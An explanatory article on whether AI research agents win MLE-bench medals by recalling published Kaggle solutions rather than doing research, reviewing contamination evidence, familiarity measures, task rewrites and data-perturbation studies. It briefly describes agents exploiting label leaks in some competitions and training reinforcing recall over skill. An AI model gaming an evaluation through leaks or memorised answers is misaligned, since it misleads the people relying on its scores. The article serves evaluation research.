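# Do AI research agents beat fixed baselines by remembering published solutions?

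## How published solutions reach a research agent, and why a fixed baseline cannot tell recall from research

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that writes code, runs experiments and submits a result without human help. A program called the scaffold prompts the model, runs its code and organises its search. To measure an agent's skill at machine-learning work, evaluators usually take a task that people have already solved, fix a reference score in advance (a frozen baseline), and count a success when the agent beats it. The baseline may be the score that earned a medal in an old data-science competition, or the result of the method in a published paper.

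People who solve such tasks tend to publish their solutions, and language models learn from public text and code. So an agent that beats the baseline may have worked out a good approach or recalled one. The difference matters for predicting how the agent will do on an unsolved problem, where it has no solution to recall. It also matters for safety policy, because Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed using scores on *MLE-bench*, a benchmark of past competitions built at OpenAI, as a measure of autonomy in AI companies' frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities.

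### Kaggle and what its competitors publish

Many of these tasks come from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions. Competitors receive examples with the correct labels attached, train a model on them, and submit predictions for a test set whose labels Kaggle holds back. Kaggle ranks the teams on a metric that it announces beforehand and gives medals to those near the top. How near depends on the size of the field:

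| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

A contest to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images drew 3,330 teams, for example, which puts the last gold at rank 16.

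Many competitors publish notebooks, which are documents that mix runnable code with explanation. Winners often explain how their solutions work in a post on the competition's forum, and some put the full code on GitHub.

### From Kaggle into training data

There is direct documentation that published notebooks end up in training data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of more than 900 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and the code models trained on it. One source of the corpus is Meta Kaggle Code, a collection of public notebooks that Kaggle releases under an open licence. The team began with 3.6 million Python notebooks, removed very short ones, broken ones and near-duplicates, and kept 580,000.

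The processing, if anything, made the notebooks more useful to a model. The team kept the explanations next to the code. They linked 42% of the notebooks to a Kaggle dataset and put the dataset's title and description at the top of each. For a smaller share, they also added the column names and four sample rows. A model trained on such a document gets the problem, then the structure of the data, then a program that handles it, which is roughly the order in which an agent encounters a benchmark task.

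The same corpus draws on the main branches of public GitHub repositories in a September 2023 archive. The team excluded files under copyleft and commercial licences, but a winner's repository with no licence at all passes that filter. Forum writeups are a less certain case. They would have to arrive through general web crawls, and for the leading commercial models outsiders cannot check, because the developers do not disclose their training data. (*StarCoder2* is popular with memory researchers for the opposite reason: *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), a study of attacks that extract training data, chose it because the whole corpus is open.)

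Chan and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that models may have trained on all public Kaggle material, including solutions and test data. They had some evidence for this from early experiments, in which GPT-4's base model could continue the data file of Kaggle's Titanic competition when given the first few rows. This shows that models can recall competition data word for word, but it is weak evidence about ordinary competitions, because Titanic is a beginners' exercise that people have copied all over the web.

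Published solutions can also reach an agent while it works. The agent in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses what makes a task hard, then searches the web and the academic literature for architectures and loss functions that might help. Other scaffolds come with a prepared knowledge base. An evaluator can read the log of a search, but recall from training leaves no log.

### Duplicates that filters miss

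Developers try to keep test material out of training data, typically by searching for matching runs of words. This catches exact duplicates, which are identical or nearly identical copies, but misses semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common exact and semantic duplicates of benchmark questions are in the training data of Olmo 3, a model with a fully public corpus. They turned texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings, and compared benchmark questions with all of the model's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. A language model then judged samples of the closest matches for programming problems. In a CodeForces programming benchmark, 78% of the problems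 had semantic duplicates. About half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark had exact duplicates in the data for the model's final stage of training. Since the search covered so little of the pretraining data, the full corpus presumably holds more.

They also fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and then tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, scores rose by about 20%, even on the half it had not trained on, and semantic duplicates raised scores as much as exact ones. Related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that the model had learned something that helped across the benchmark but was much narrower than reasoning.

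This is a problem for Kaggle tasks, where competitors routinely rewrite each other's ideas. Lozhkov and colleagues filtered notebooks by grouping files that share most of their short token sequences and keeping one from each group. This removes copied notebooks but keeps new implementations of the same winning idea, so one strategy can probably appear in a corpus many times. How much this helps an agent is a separate question, because Spiesberger and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model on short questions, and an agent that spends a day training models can fail for many reasons besides forgetting the right idea.

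### MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests agents on past Kaggle competitions. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, excluded community-run ones, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. They rated 22 as low complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated another 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high.

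For each competition, the agent gets the description and the data, a machine with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It submits a file of predictions. It can use a tool to check whether the file's format is valid, but the tool gives no score. The grader then compares the result with a snapshot of the final human leaderboard, as if the agent had taken part. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze.

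Kaggle often keeps test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, the benchmark's designers made a new test set from part of the original training data, usually a tenth, and checked that it resembled the old one so that comparison with the human leaderboard would stay roughly fair. But competitors had already received that training data with its labels. Where Kaggle did release the original test labels, those are public too. In either case, a model may have seen the test answers during training.

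Two rules address this. The predictions must come from a model separate from the agent, normally one the agent has trained for the task, so the agent may not fill in the submission file from its own knowledge. The agent also may not look at other people's solutions online.

In 2024 the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold that searches a tree of candidate programs. Its medal rate was 16.9%. By November 2026 Chen and colleagues reported 70.7% in 24 hours, which matched the best earlier result in their comparison. In 48 hours they reached 76.0%, or medals in 57 of 75 competitions. Each figure comes from a single run, and their comparison leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), a team at Huawei reported an average of 70.2% over three 24-hour runs.

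For scale, Chan and colleagues could find only nine people who had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. The rise since 2024 is real, but it has several causes. The newer systems use better models, different scaffolds and often stronger hardware, and their models have probably trained on more of the public record, since training corpora keep growing. The Huawei agent could download only software packages and public model weights, so it did not get its medals by looking up writeups during the run. The medal rate does not show whether its model remembered any writeups.

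Medals are also a coarse measure of quality. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal.

### Answers, code, strategy and skill

"Recall" covers several things, and one of the 75 competitions, Detecting Insults in Social Commentary, can illustrate them all. Competitors received 3,947 labelled comments and had to score another 2,235 by how likely each was to be an insult. The metric, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen insult scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 50 teams and a gold threshold of 0.83321, the score at rank 5. Under Kaggle's rules for a field that size, rank 20 earns a bronze. Kaggle has since released the test labels, and MLE-bench grades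 submissions against them.

An agent could win a medal here by remembering an answer, code or a strategy, or by using general skill. With a remembered answer, the model behind the agent has seen the released label file and recalls which test comments count as insults. With remembered code, it has seen a strong team's notebook and writes out much the same program, including its settings. With a remembered strategy, it has read a writeup and kept only an idea, for example that features built from short runs of letters catch misspelt insults, and it writes its own program around that idea. With general skill, the agent reads some comments, notices the misspellings, tries several approaches and keeps the one that does best on data it held back.

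The rule that predictions must come from a separate model prevents an agent from directly submitting remembered answers. It doesn't prevent the agent from reusing remembered code, because code recalled from a public notebook still trains a real model. To address this, MLE-bench bans plagiarism and uses a tool to compare submitted code with public notebooks. Neither measure addresses the reuse of remembered high-level strategies, which Chan and colleagues concede is difficult to detect.

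Strategy and skill are hard to separate. An engineer who knows that runs of letters work well on misspelled text learned it somewhere, and one can argue that an agent is entitled to learn from old writeups as people do. Contamination here means a score raised by training on material about the test tasks in a way that does not help on new ones. An agent that would think of letter runs for any messy text has a skill, but if it uses them only because it recognises this competition, its medal predicts little about how it will do on the next problem.

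### Why the medal looks the same

The grader in the insults competition receives 2,235 numbers and computes one AUC from them. A score of 0.84 earns gold whether the approach came from a writeup or from a day of experiments. A little probability makes the difficulty exact. Let "recall" mean that the agent's approach came from a published solution to the task, and "research" that the agent worked it out:

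odds of recall after a medal = odds of recall before × P(medal | recall) ÷ P(medal | research)

If recall and research both usually lead to a medal, the last two terms nearly cancel, and a medal barely changes the odds. A baseline would be informative if recall could rarely reach it, but recall can often reach medal thresholds because they lie at or below the scores of the teams whose solutions are most worth publishing. In the insults competition, a faithful copy of any of the top twenty entries would be enough for a bronze.

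Freezing the baseline makes this worse. In a live competition, every team can use a strong public notebook, so the field catches up and a copy of it earns an ordinary rank. Once the competition closes, the threshold stops moving. Winners then explain what worked, and an agent tested years later can use explanations that the original teams did not have. The agent also has newer tools. Chan and colleagues note that progress in methods may have made older competitions easier, so an agent could also win a medal without recalling the solution or doing much research.

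A record of the run gives only limited help in telling recall from research. *ScienceFlow* traces one 24-hour attempt at the iceberg competition. The agent trained image networks, got stuck, went back to an earlier saved state, and fed the networks' outputs into tree-based models, together with features of the radar's angle. Its error on validation data fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597. This may well be research, but an agent that half-remembered a writeup would also have to rebuild the method on its own data and would also hit dead ends. The trace shows that the agent tried the angle features, but not where the idea came from.

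The ambiguity is more harmful when developers train agents on the same score, because the reward then strengthens any behavior that raised the score, including recall. To separate recall from research, an evaluator has to change or measure what the model could have remembered and see whether the score changes.

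## Whether scores rise with a model's familiarity with a competition

Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition in MLE-bench and checked whether it scored higher on the more familiar ones. If an agent wins by recalling writeups, its scores should rise with familiarity, but the researchers found no such relationship. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o did well mainly where it knew the winning posts best. The test could easily have missed a weaker effect, because the measure of familiarity was crude and GPT-4o often failed for reasons unrelated to what it knew.

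### The measure and the result

A language model reads text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. It tends to assign higher probabilities to the tokens of documents it saw in training. Chan and colleagues therefore defined a model's familiarity with a document of n tokens as

familiarity = [p(t₁) + p(t₂ | t₁) + … + p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

Each term is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. They measured the familiarity of GPT-4o's base model, the version before it was trained to be an assistant. For each competition, they averaged the model's familiarity with the main page and with the five most popular discussion posts, which typically came from winners.

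They also needed scores that they could compare across competitions with different metrics, so they put each one on a common scale:

scaled score = (agent's score − sample submission's score) ÷ (gold threshold − sample submission's score)

The sample submission is the example file that shows competitors the required format. In the insults competition, a file that gives every comment the same value would get an AUC of 0.5, and the gold threshold is 0.83321. An agent with an AUC of 0.75 would have a scaled score of about 0.75, which means it got three quarters of the way to gold. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because both differences change sign. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* still used this kind of scaling in 2026.

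Chan and colleagues plotted the scaled scores against familiarity and saw no correlation. They give no coefficient or confidence interval in the text, so a reader can't tell how large an effect the data rule out.

### What average probability picks up

The usual way to measure how well a model predicts a text is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Familiarity uses the ordinary mean instead, and the two can disagree. Take two texts of four tokens each:

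| | Token probabilities | Familiarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Text B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.74 | 3.2 |

Text B is more familiar to the model by mean probability, but text A is more familiar by perplexity, where lower means more predictable. The measures disagree because the model gave the last token of text B a very low probability. One such token can raise perplexity sharply, but it can lower the mean probability by at most 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The choice of measure matters because the informative part of a writeup may be a few unexpected words, such as the name of the winning trick.

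Boilerplate makes the problem worse, because Kaggle pages share a lot of standard text about deadlines, prizes and file formats that a model can predict whether or not it has seen the particular page. Suppose a model gives an average probability of 0.5 to the tokens of a page it has trained on and 0.4 to those of a similar page it has never seen. If boilerplate with an average probability of 0.95 replaced 30% of the unseen page, that page's familiarity would rise to 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.565, above the seen page's 0.5. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by averaging only over the tokens that carry the content of a statement, such as the name of a city or a disease, on the grounds that function words and shared phrasing would otherwise dominate.

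Switching to perplexity would not solve the whole problem, since some texts are easier to predict than others. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) tested several measures on models whose training data is public. Plain loss, the logarithm of perplexity, separated datasets in the training data from unseen ones with an AUC of only 75.7%. Chan and colleagues had no set of comparable posts that GPT-4o had definitely not seen, so they could not check how well their measure worked. If the model had seen nearly all of the posts, the differences in measured familiarity might mostly reflect how the posts were written.

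### Why an effect could stay hidden

With the AIDE scaffold, GPT-4o produced a valid submission in 54.9% of attempts and won a medal in 8.7%. Agents ran out of memory or disk space, ignored the tool for checking whether their submission was valid, and got stuck on bugs. The scaled score helps somewhat because it distinguishes between attempts that win no medal, but a remembered idea can't raise the score if the code crashes.

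A rough calculation suggests that the familiarity test could probably have detected a large effect, but not a small one. Suppose exposure to the writeups has a correlation of 0.4 with scores, and measured familiarity has a correlation of only 0.5 with exposure. If nothing else connects familiarity to scores, the correlation between them would be about 0.2. With 75 competitions and the usual 5% significance level, a study would detect a correlation of that size only about 40% of the time, and a correlation of 0.32 about 80% of the time. For comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.32 between memorization probability and performance on variants of a set of school mathematics problems, and another study that found 0.88 between word-for-word generation and test performance.

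Popularity could also hide an effect of familiarity on scores. A popular competition leaves more posts and notebooks on the web, which should raise familiarity, but it also tends to have a harder gold threshold. Gold went to the top 0.5% of teams in the iceberg contest and to the top 10% in the much smaller insults contest. Because scores are scaled to the gold threshold, the same quality of work would earn a lower scaled score in the more popular contest. Recall might therefore raise scores on popular competitions while harder thresholds lower them, leaving the plot flat. Comparing competitions with similar numbers of teams and similar complexity would reduce this problem but leave few competitions in each group.

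An agent could know a post describing a winning entry well and still fail to build any of the entry in 24 hours, since it may combine many models that took a team weeks to build. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, suggests that exposure can matter less when a model has to write a program. Models either answered directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, to compute the answer. Gemini 3 Pro showed signs of exposure to about 90% of the material and got 94.85% of one type of question right when answering directly. GPT-4.1 showed signs of exposure to about 30% and got 85.66% right. Across the models tested, those with more exposure tended to score higher on direct answers, but exposure was only weakly associated with scores when the models wrote Prolog. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study compares models instead of tasks,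 and the models also differ in general ability.

The final gap is that Chan and colleagues measured familiarity in the base version of GPT-4o, but the tuned version attempted the competitions. Tuning can change how readily a model uses what it has learned, and it can also expose the model to more competition material. If a developer trains a model on old competitions during reinforcement learning, the base model's probabilities will not reflect that training.

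### Two signs of memory

Chan and colleagues did see memorization elsewhere, first in GPT-4's base model, which could continue the Titanic data. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of recall systematically. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a data file from its first rows, supply the next row from a random point in the file, and fill in a distinctive value in a row, such as a name. Both models passed all three tests on the Titanic data. On two other well-known datasets, they could recite the opening rows but not random ones, perhaps because notebooks often print the first few rows. Neither model showed any memory of Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle dataset from 2022.

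Bordt and colleagues also showed that this memory affected performance. They had the models predict labels directly from a few examples, then repeated the test after making small changes to the data, such as altering digits that didn't matter and renaming columns. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorized datasets but not on the unseen ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between familiarity and scores, because it compares each dataset with an altered version of itself. However, the test concerns remembered answers, which agents in MLE-bench may not submit directly.

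The second sign came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chan and colleagues tried to include it, but the interface kept blocking its outputs for "recitation", Google's label for output that reproduces existing text too closely. Gemini may have been copying Kaggle solutions, or the filter may have reacted to standard code that appears in thousands of notebooks. The paper doesn't identify the text that triggered it. The comparison therefore left out a model with a visible tendency to recite, and the reassuring results about GPT-4o do not extend to that model.

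### Medals by competition date

If agents score well by recalling published solutions, they should also do better on old competitions, which people have had years to write about. Chan and colleagues plotted medals against the date each competition ended. Models won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but did poorly on later ones.

Recall would produce this pattern, but Chan and colleagues point out that the recent competitions are often harder. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 19.0% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 3.2% at medium and 5.6% at high. If the newer competitions are mostly of medium or high complexity, that alone could explain the decline after 2022. The plot doesn't separate the two explanations, so it neither supports nor undermines the familiarity result.

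*FIRE-Bench* (2026) makes a more careful comparison on a different kind of task, in which agents try to rediscover the findings of published papers. It rated tasks as easy, medium or hard without looking at the agents' results and then, within each difficulty level, compared agents' scores on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. It found no systematic advantage on the older papers.

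### CoDeC and other newer tests

Better ways of measuring exposure have appeared since 2024. Zawalski and colleagues proposed one called CoDeC, which compares a model with itself. The evaluator takes a text from a dataset and records the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens. The evaluator then puts another text from the same dataset in front of it and measures again. If the model has never seen the dataset, the extra example usually helps, since it reveals the style, vocabulary and format. If the model trained on the dataset, it already knows these things, and the extra text may disrupt a memorized sequence. The score for a dataset of N texts is

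CoDeC score = (number of texts whose average log-probability falls when another text comes first) ÷ N

Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and one below 60% as no evidence of it. CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9% on the same models where plain loss reached 75.7%. It gives stable results with as few as 100 texts, and an evaluator can create enough by cutting long documents into passages.

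In principle, an evaluator could cut each competition's writeups into passages, compute a CoDeC score for each competition and redo the plot. Because CoDeC measures a change in probability, easily predictable prose would distort it less. The evaluator would first have to remove boilerplate, because near-identical texts make each other easier to predict, which lowers the score even when the model trained on them.

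CoDeC may not be precise enough for the familiarity test, however. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models and got correct outcomes in only 201 of 335 cases. CoDeC could roughly distinguish training sources from unrelated benchmarks, but it could not identify which part of a dataset a model had trained on. With the Pythia models, it flagged both the training and held-out portions of four text collections at all four model sizes. Applied to Kaggle, it might show that a model had read many competition posts, which is likely anyway, but miss the differences between competitions that the test depends on.

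Another method in their study, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. For Kaggle, those could be posts written after the training cutoff. But the method gave false alarms when the two sets differed in other ways. It wrongly flagged parts of two benchmarks as training data for the OLMo 2 models. The same could easily happen with Kaggle posts, because recent ones discuss newer models and tools.

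Large, heavily tuned models now matter most and are also the hardest to test. CoDeC needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its chat training makes it tend to end the text and start a dialogue. The largest models, however, tend to get very low scores. Zawalski and colleagues take this as a sign that large models rely more on general knowledge, but it could also mean that the test misses memorized material, since Bordt and colleagues found somewhat more memorization in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

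Two other papers study exposure during reinforcement learning, which a test of the base model misses. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) mixes half of the questions from two mathematics contests into a model's training, so that researchers know which ones a detector should find. *LaRA* (2026) looks for differences in a model's internal layers between examples it trained on and examples it didn't. Both methods need adapting before researchers can use them to test an agent that works on a task for a day.

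For closed models, an evaluator can instead ask the model to complete a text. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions, tested three frontier models this way by giving them the first 35% of a long question, with or without the name and year of the exam. It found no strong evidence of memorization. A version for Kaggle could give the model the opening of a winner's post and check whether the completion includes the winning method. This would test memory of strategy more directly than any average over tokens. A correct completion would be convincing evidence if the method was unusual, but an incorrect one would prove little, since a model may have memorized a method that a particular prompt doesn't elicit.

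How much a negative result means depends on the sensitivity of the test, which Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out for tests that average a score over many items. Let m be the number of items and e the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting exposure, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of exposed items must be at least about

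2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

With 75 competitions, that is 29% for a gap of one standard deviation and 57% for half that gap. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes a well-measured set of unseen items and Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for small samples. They also found that paraphrased text leaves a weaker trace than exact copies, which would make it harder to detect a strategy that appeared in a model's training data in many different wordings.

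### Newer agents

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the familiarity test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Later work on Kaggle agents has either used other checks or treated the problem as a limitation. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares its agent's code with public solutions. *AgentGA* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have seen full solutions and says its scores should be read as the performance of a system with whatever public knowledge it has. Chan and colleagues did not guarantee that their finding would hold for future models, and they still listed contamination as a concern in their 2025 conference slides.

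Repeating the test would be more informative now than in 2024. The best agents win medals in about 70% of the competitions, so crashes and invalid files would affect fewer results. Stronger agents also have a better chance of turning a remembered idea into working code. For closed models, only the developers have the access needed to run the test properly. Outsiders could use a model with a public training corpus, such as Olmo 3, and search the corpus for writeups instead of guessing from the model's probabilities, but the model would have to be good enough to win medals.

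## Rewriting tasks so that the competition cannot be recognised

Another way to test for recall is to disguise the task. If an agent wins medals because it recognises a competition and remembers how people won it, its medal rate should fall when the name and other identifying details are removed. Chan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, and its medal rate hardly changed. This agrees with their finding that scores did not rise with familiarity, but GPT-4o won so few medals that the experiment could have missed a sizeable loss, and the one rewrite they publish still contains details that identify the competition. Some studies that also disguise the data find clear drops in accuracy, though these drops partly reflect the loss of useful knowledge.

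### The rewritten descriptions

Chan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of all 75 competitions by hand. They took out the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text that an agent did not strictly need. They also added a setting to the AIDE scaffold that hides its own references to Kaggle. Then they ran GPT-4o with AIDE ten times on the rewritten tasks:

| Descriptions | Medal rate | Standard error |
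|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5% | 0.6 points |
| Rewritten | 8.4% | 1.0 points |

The published rewrite is of a 2019 competition on predicting the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. The original page opens with promotional text, explains why chemists want faster predictions, names the four universities behind the contest, and lists deadlines and prizes. The rewrite replaces all this with one sentence about what to predict, but keeps the list of data files almost word for word.

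Some useful information went too. The original gives the formula for the metric, while the rewrite only describes it in a line. The rewrite also omits a warning that several of the files cover only the training molecules. (This competition has problems under either description. OpenAI's code repository for MLE-bench notes that one of its files lacks the test molecules.)

### How large a loss the experiment could miss

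The two medal rates differ by 0.1 points, with a standard error of √(0.6² + 1.0²) = 1.17 points. The 95% interval runs from a gain of 2.2 points to a loss of 2.4, which would be 28% of the original score. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with GPT-4o losing more than a quarter of its medals when it could no longer recognise the competition. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss were about 3.3 points, or nearly 40% of the score.

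Much of the problem is that GPT-4o wins few medals to begin with. Its medal rate of 8.5% means six or seven medals per run, and about two thirds of them came from the 22 low-complexity competitions, where knowing the winner's trick probably matters least. In Chan and colleagues' breakdown of the main results by problem type, GPT-4o won no medals in 11 of 19 categories, including object detection, image segmentation and forecasting. Rewriting the tasks can't lower a medal rate that is already zero. The scaled scores used in the familiarity test would have picked up smaller changes, but Chan and colleagues report only medals for this experiment.

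A stronger agent would make the same experiment much more precise. MLEvolve, an agent that uses Gemini 3 Pro, has a medal rate of 61.3% on OpenAI's leaderboard, with a standard error of 1.33 points. If its medal rate on rewritten tasks had the same standard error, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates would be ±3.7 points, or about 6% of the leaderboard rate.

Before rewriting the tasks, an evaluator would have to exclude a few competitions. OpenAI lists four in which the files that agents receive leak the test labels or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one of them, Random Acts of Pizza, a column with the giver's username reveals the outcome. An agent that exploits such a leak will win a medal however well the evaluator disguises the task.

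### What the rewrite left in place

The published rewrite keeps the original file names, column names and row numbers. The target column is still `scalar_coupling_constant`, the files include `mulliken_charges.csv` and `magnetic_shielding_tensors.csv`, and the example submission begins at row 2324604. Public notebooks for the competition have to use the same names to load the data, so a model that had read a few of them could probably recognise the competition. Chan and colleagues describe changes only to the text, so the data files presumably stayed the same in all 75 competitions.

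Some Kaggle notebooks in the StarCoder 2 corpus open with the dataset's title, description, column names and sample rows. The MLE-bench rewrites remove the title and most of the description, but a model trained on such a notebook could still recognise the dataset from its column names and rows.

The experiment therefore tests only whether GPT-4o needed the competition's name or original wording to retrieve a solution, which is narrower than testing for recall in general. Chan and colleagues don't report asking GPT-4o to name the competition behind each rewritten task, which would have been a useful check. If it could name most of them, the unchanged medal rate would be poor evidence against recall.

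### Changing the data as well

In the study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found a drop in accuracy on memorized datasets, Bordt and colleagues disguised the data itself. They first established which datasets the models had memorized. GPT-4 correctly supplied the next row in 222 of 250 attempts on the Titanic data and 125 of 136 on Iris, a set of flower measurements. On a diabetes dataset, it got only 79 of 250 rows right but filled in a missing measurement in 243 of 250 cases. On Adult, a dataset of incomes, it completed no rows, although it could recite the start of the file.

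They also had the models guess only the first token of the next row and compared their accuracy with that of simple statistical predictors. GPT-4 was right 96% of the time on Iris, against 50% for the best predictor, but on Adult it did no better than the predictor. Passing these tests is close to conclusive evidence of memorisation, because nobody can guess random measurements to several digits, but failing any completion test is weaker evidence that the model has not memorised the data.

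Bordt and colleagues then gave the models 20 labelled rows and asked them to predict the label of another. They did this with four versions of each dataset:

- **Original:** the data as it appears in the public file, with a prompt that names the dataset.
- **Perturbed:** the same prompt, but with small changes to the digits of every non-zero number, typically about 1% of its value, and new values for names and ID numbers.
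- **Task:** the perturbed data with reworded column names ("BMI" becomes "Body Mass Index"), recoded categories, rounded numbers and a prompt that doesn't name the dataset.
- **Statistical:** columns named X1, X2 and so on, with all values converted to numbers on a common scale.

They confirmed that these changes made no significant difference to the underlying statistical problem. GPT-4's accuracy on the five older datasets, in percent, was:

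| Version | Titanic | Adult | Diabetes | Wine | Iris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 81 | 74 | 96 | 99 | 89.2 |
| Perturbed | 82 | 81 | 73 | 95 | 95 | 85.2 |
| Task | 80 | 79 | 73 | 87 | 95 | 82.8 |
| Statistical | 65 | 63 | 62 | 90 | 92 | 74.4 |
| Logistic regression, for comparison | 79 | 86 | 78 | 98 | 97 | 87.6 |

Average accuracy on the older datasets fell by 6.4 points between the original and task versions. It rose slightly, from 69.0% to 70.3%, on four datasets that GPT-4 had not memorized. Titanic accounts for half of the drop. Accuracy on the diabetes data fell by only one point, even though GPT-4 had memorized much of that file, so memorizing a dataset evidently doesn't always help a model predict its labels.

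The Titanic column also shows that GPT-4 needed the exact data to retrieve the answers. Its score fell 14 points when the digits, names and IDs were changed but the prompt still named the dataset. It fell only another 2 when the dataset's name was removed and the columns were reworded. The MLE-bench experiment, as far as the paper describes it, left the data unchanged. Remembered strategies may work differently, because a competition's topic could be enough for an agent to recall a winning idea.

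Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment with two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Accuracy on the older datasets fell by about 3 points between the original and task versions. These models seem to have memorized only the opening rows of most files, so the smaller drop is consistent with memory being the cause. The older datasets may also be slightly more sensitive to rewording for some other reason.

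### Masking also removes knowledge

A column called "Glucose" may help a model recall a dataset it has memorized. The name also lets the model use the fact that high glucose suggests diabetes, which is useful even on a new medical dataset. If an evaluator renames the column "Feature 2", the model loses both kinds of help, and the evaluator can't tell from a lower score which loss caused it.

The statistical version of Bordt and colleagues' data shows how much knowledge a rewrite can remove. GPT-4's average accuracy was lower on the statistical version than on the task version, by 8.4 points for the older datasets and by about 15 points for the four unmemorized ones. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorized those four, so most of the loss on them must come from hiding what the columns mean and the natural scale of the values.

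A larger test of masking comes from Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, a study of how to turn a language model's knowledge into decision trees. They asked four models to classify rows without any labelled examples. In the masked condition, they replaced the column names with numbers and the labels with "Class 0" and "Class 1". They used six fairly recent datasets, including two that appeared after the newest of the four models and two synthetic ones from 2025 Kaggle competitions. Masking lowered accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20.14 points on average over all 24. The averages for each dataset vary widely:

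| Dataset | Origin | Average drop across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 2018 | 4.1 points |
| Glioma | 2022 | 39.4 points |
| Loan | 2025, synthetic | 20.3 points |
| Personality | 2025, synthetic | 26.6 points |
| Paddy | July 2025 | 3.0 points |
| Students | July 2025 | 27.5 points |

Lost knowledge, rather than memorization, probably explains most of the 20-point drop, because accuracy fell just as clearly on datasets whose records the models can't have seen. Qiu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion but warn that their test can't rule out memorization.

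Their masking also made the problem harder for a reason unrelated to memory or medical knowledge. Without examples, a model cannot know which diagnosis "Class 0" stands for. On Glioma, which has two classes, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 89% to 34%, so it would have done better with its answers reversed. A masked task must remain solvable to be a fair test. Bordt and colleagues' study did not have this problem because every version of the data included labelled rows that showed what the labels stood for.

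### Comparing the drops on old and new tasks

An evaluator can separate memory from knowledge by masking new tasks as well as old ones. Masking removes useful knowledge from both, but only the old tasks have published solutions for the model to remember. Here is an example with invented medal rates:

| | Original | Masked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| New tasks | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

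The 30-point gap between old and new tasks could simply mean that the new ones are harder. The 20-point drop on old tasks could be entirely lost knowledge. But if masking costs 10 points where there is nothing to remember, the other 10 points on the old tasks are an estimate of the effect of memory:

effect of memory = (70 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 10 points

This calculation gives 6.4 − (−1.3) = 7.7 points for GPT-4 in Bordt and colleagues' study, using the original and task versions. In Qiu and colleagues' study, the drop is 21.7 points on the two older datasets and 19.3 on the four from 2025, a difference of only 2.4. Since the drops on single datasets range from 3 to 39 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

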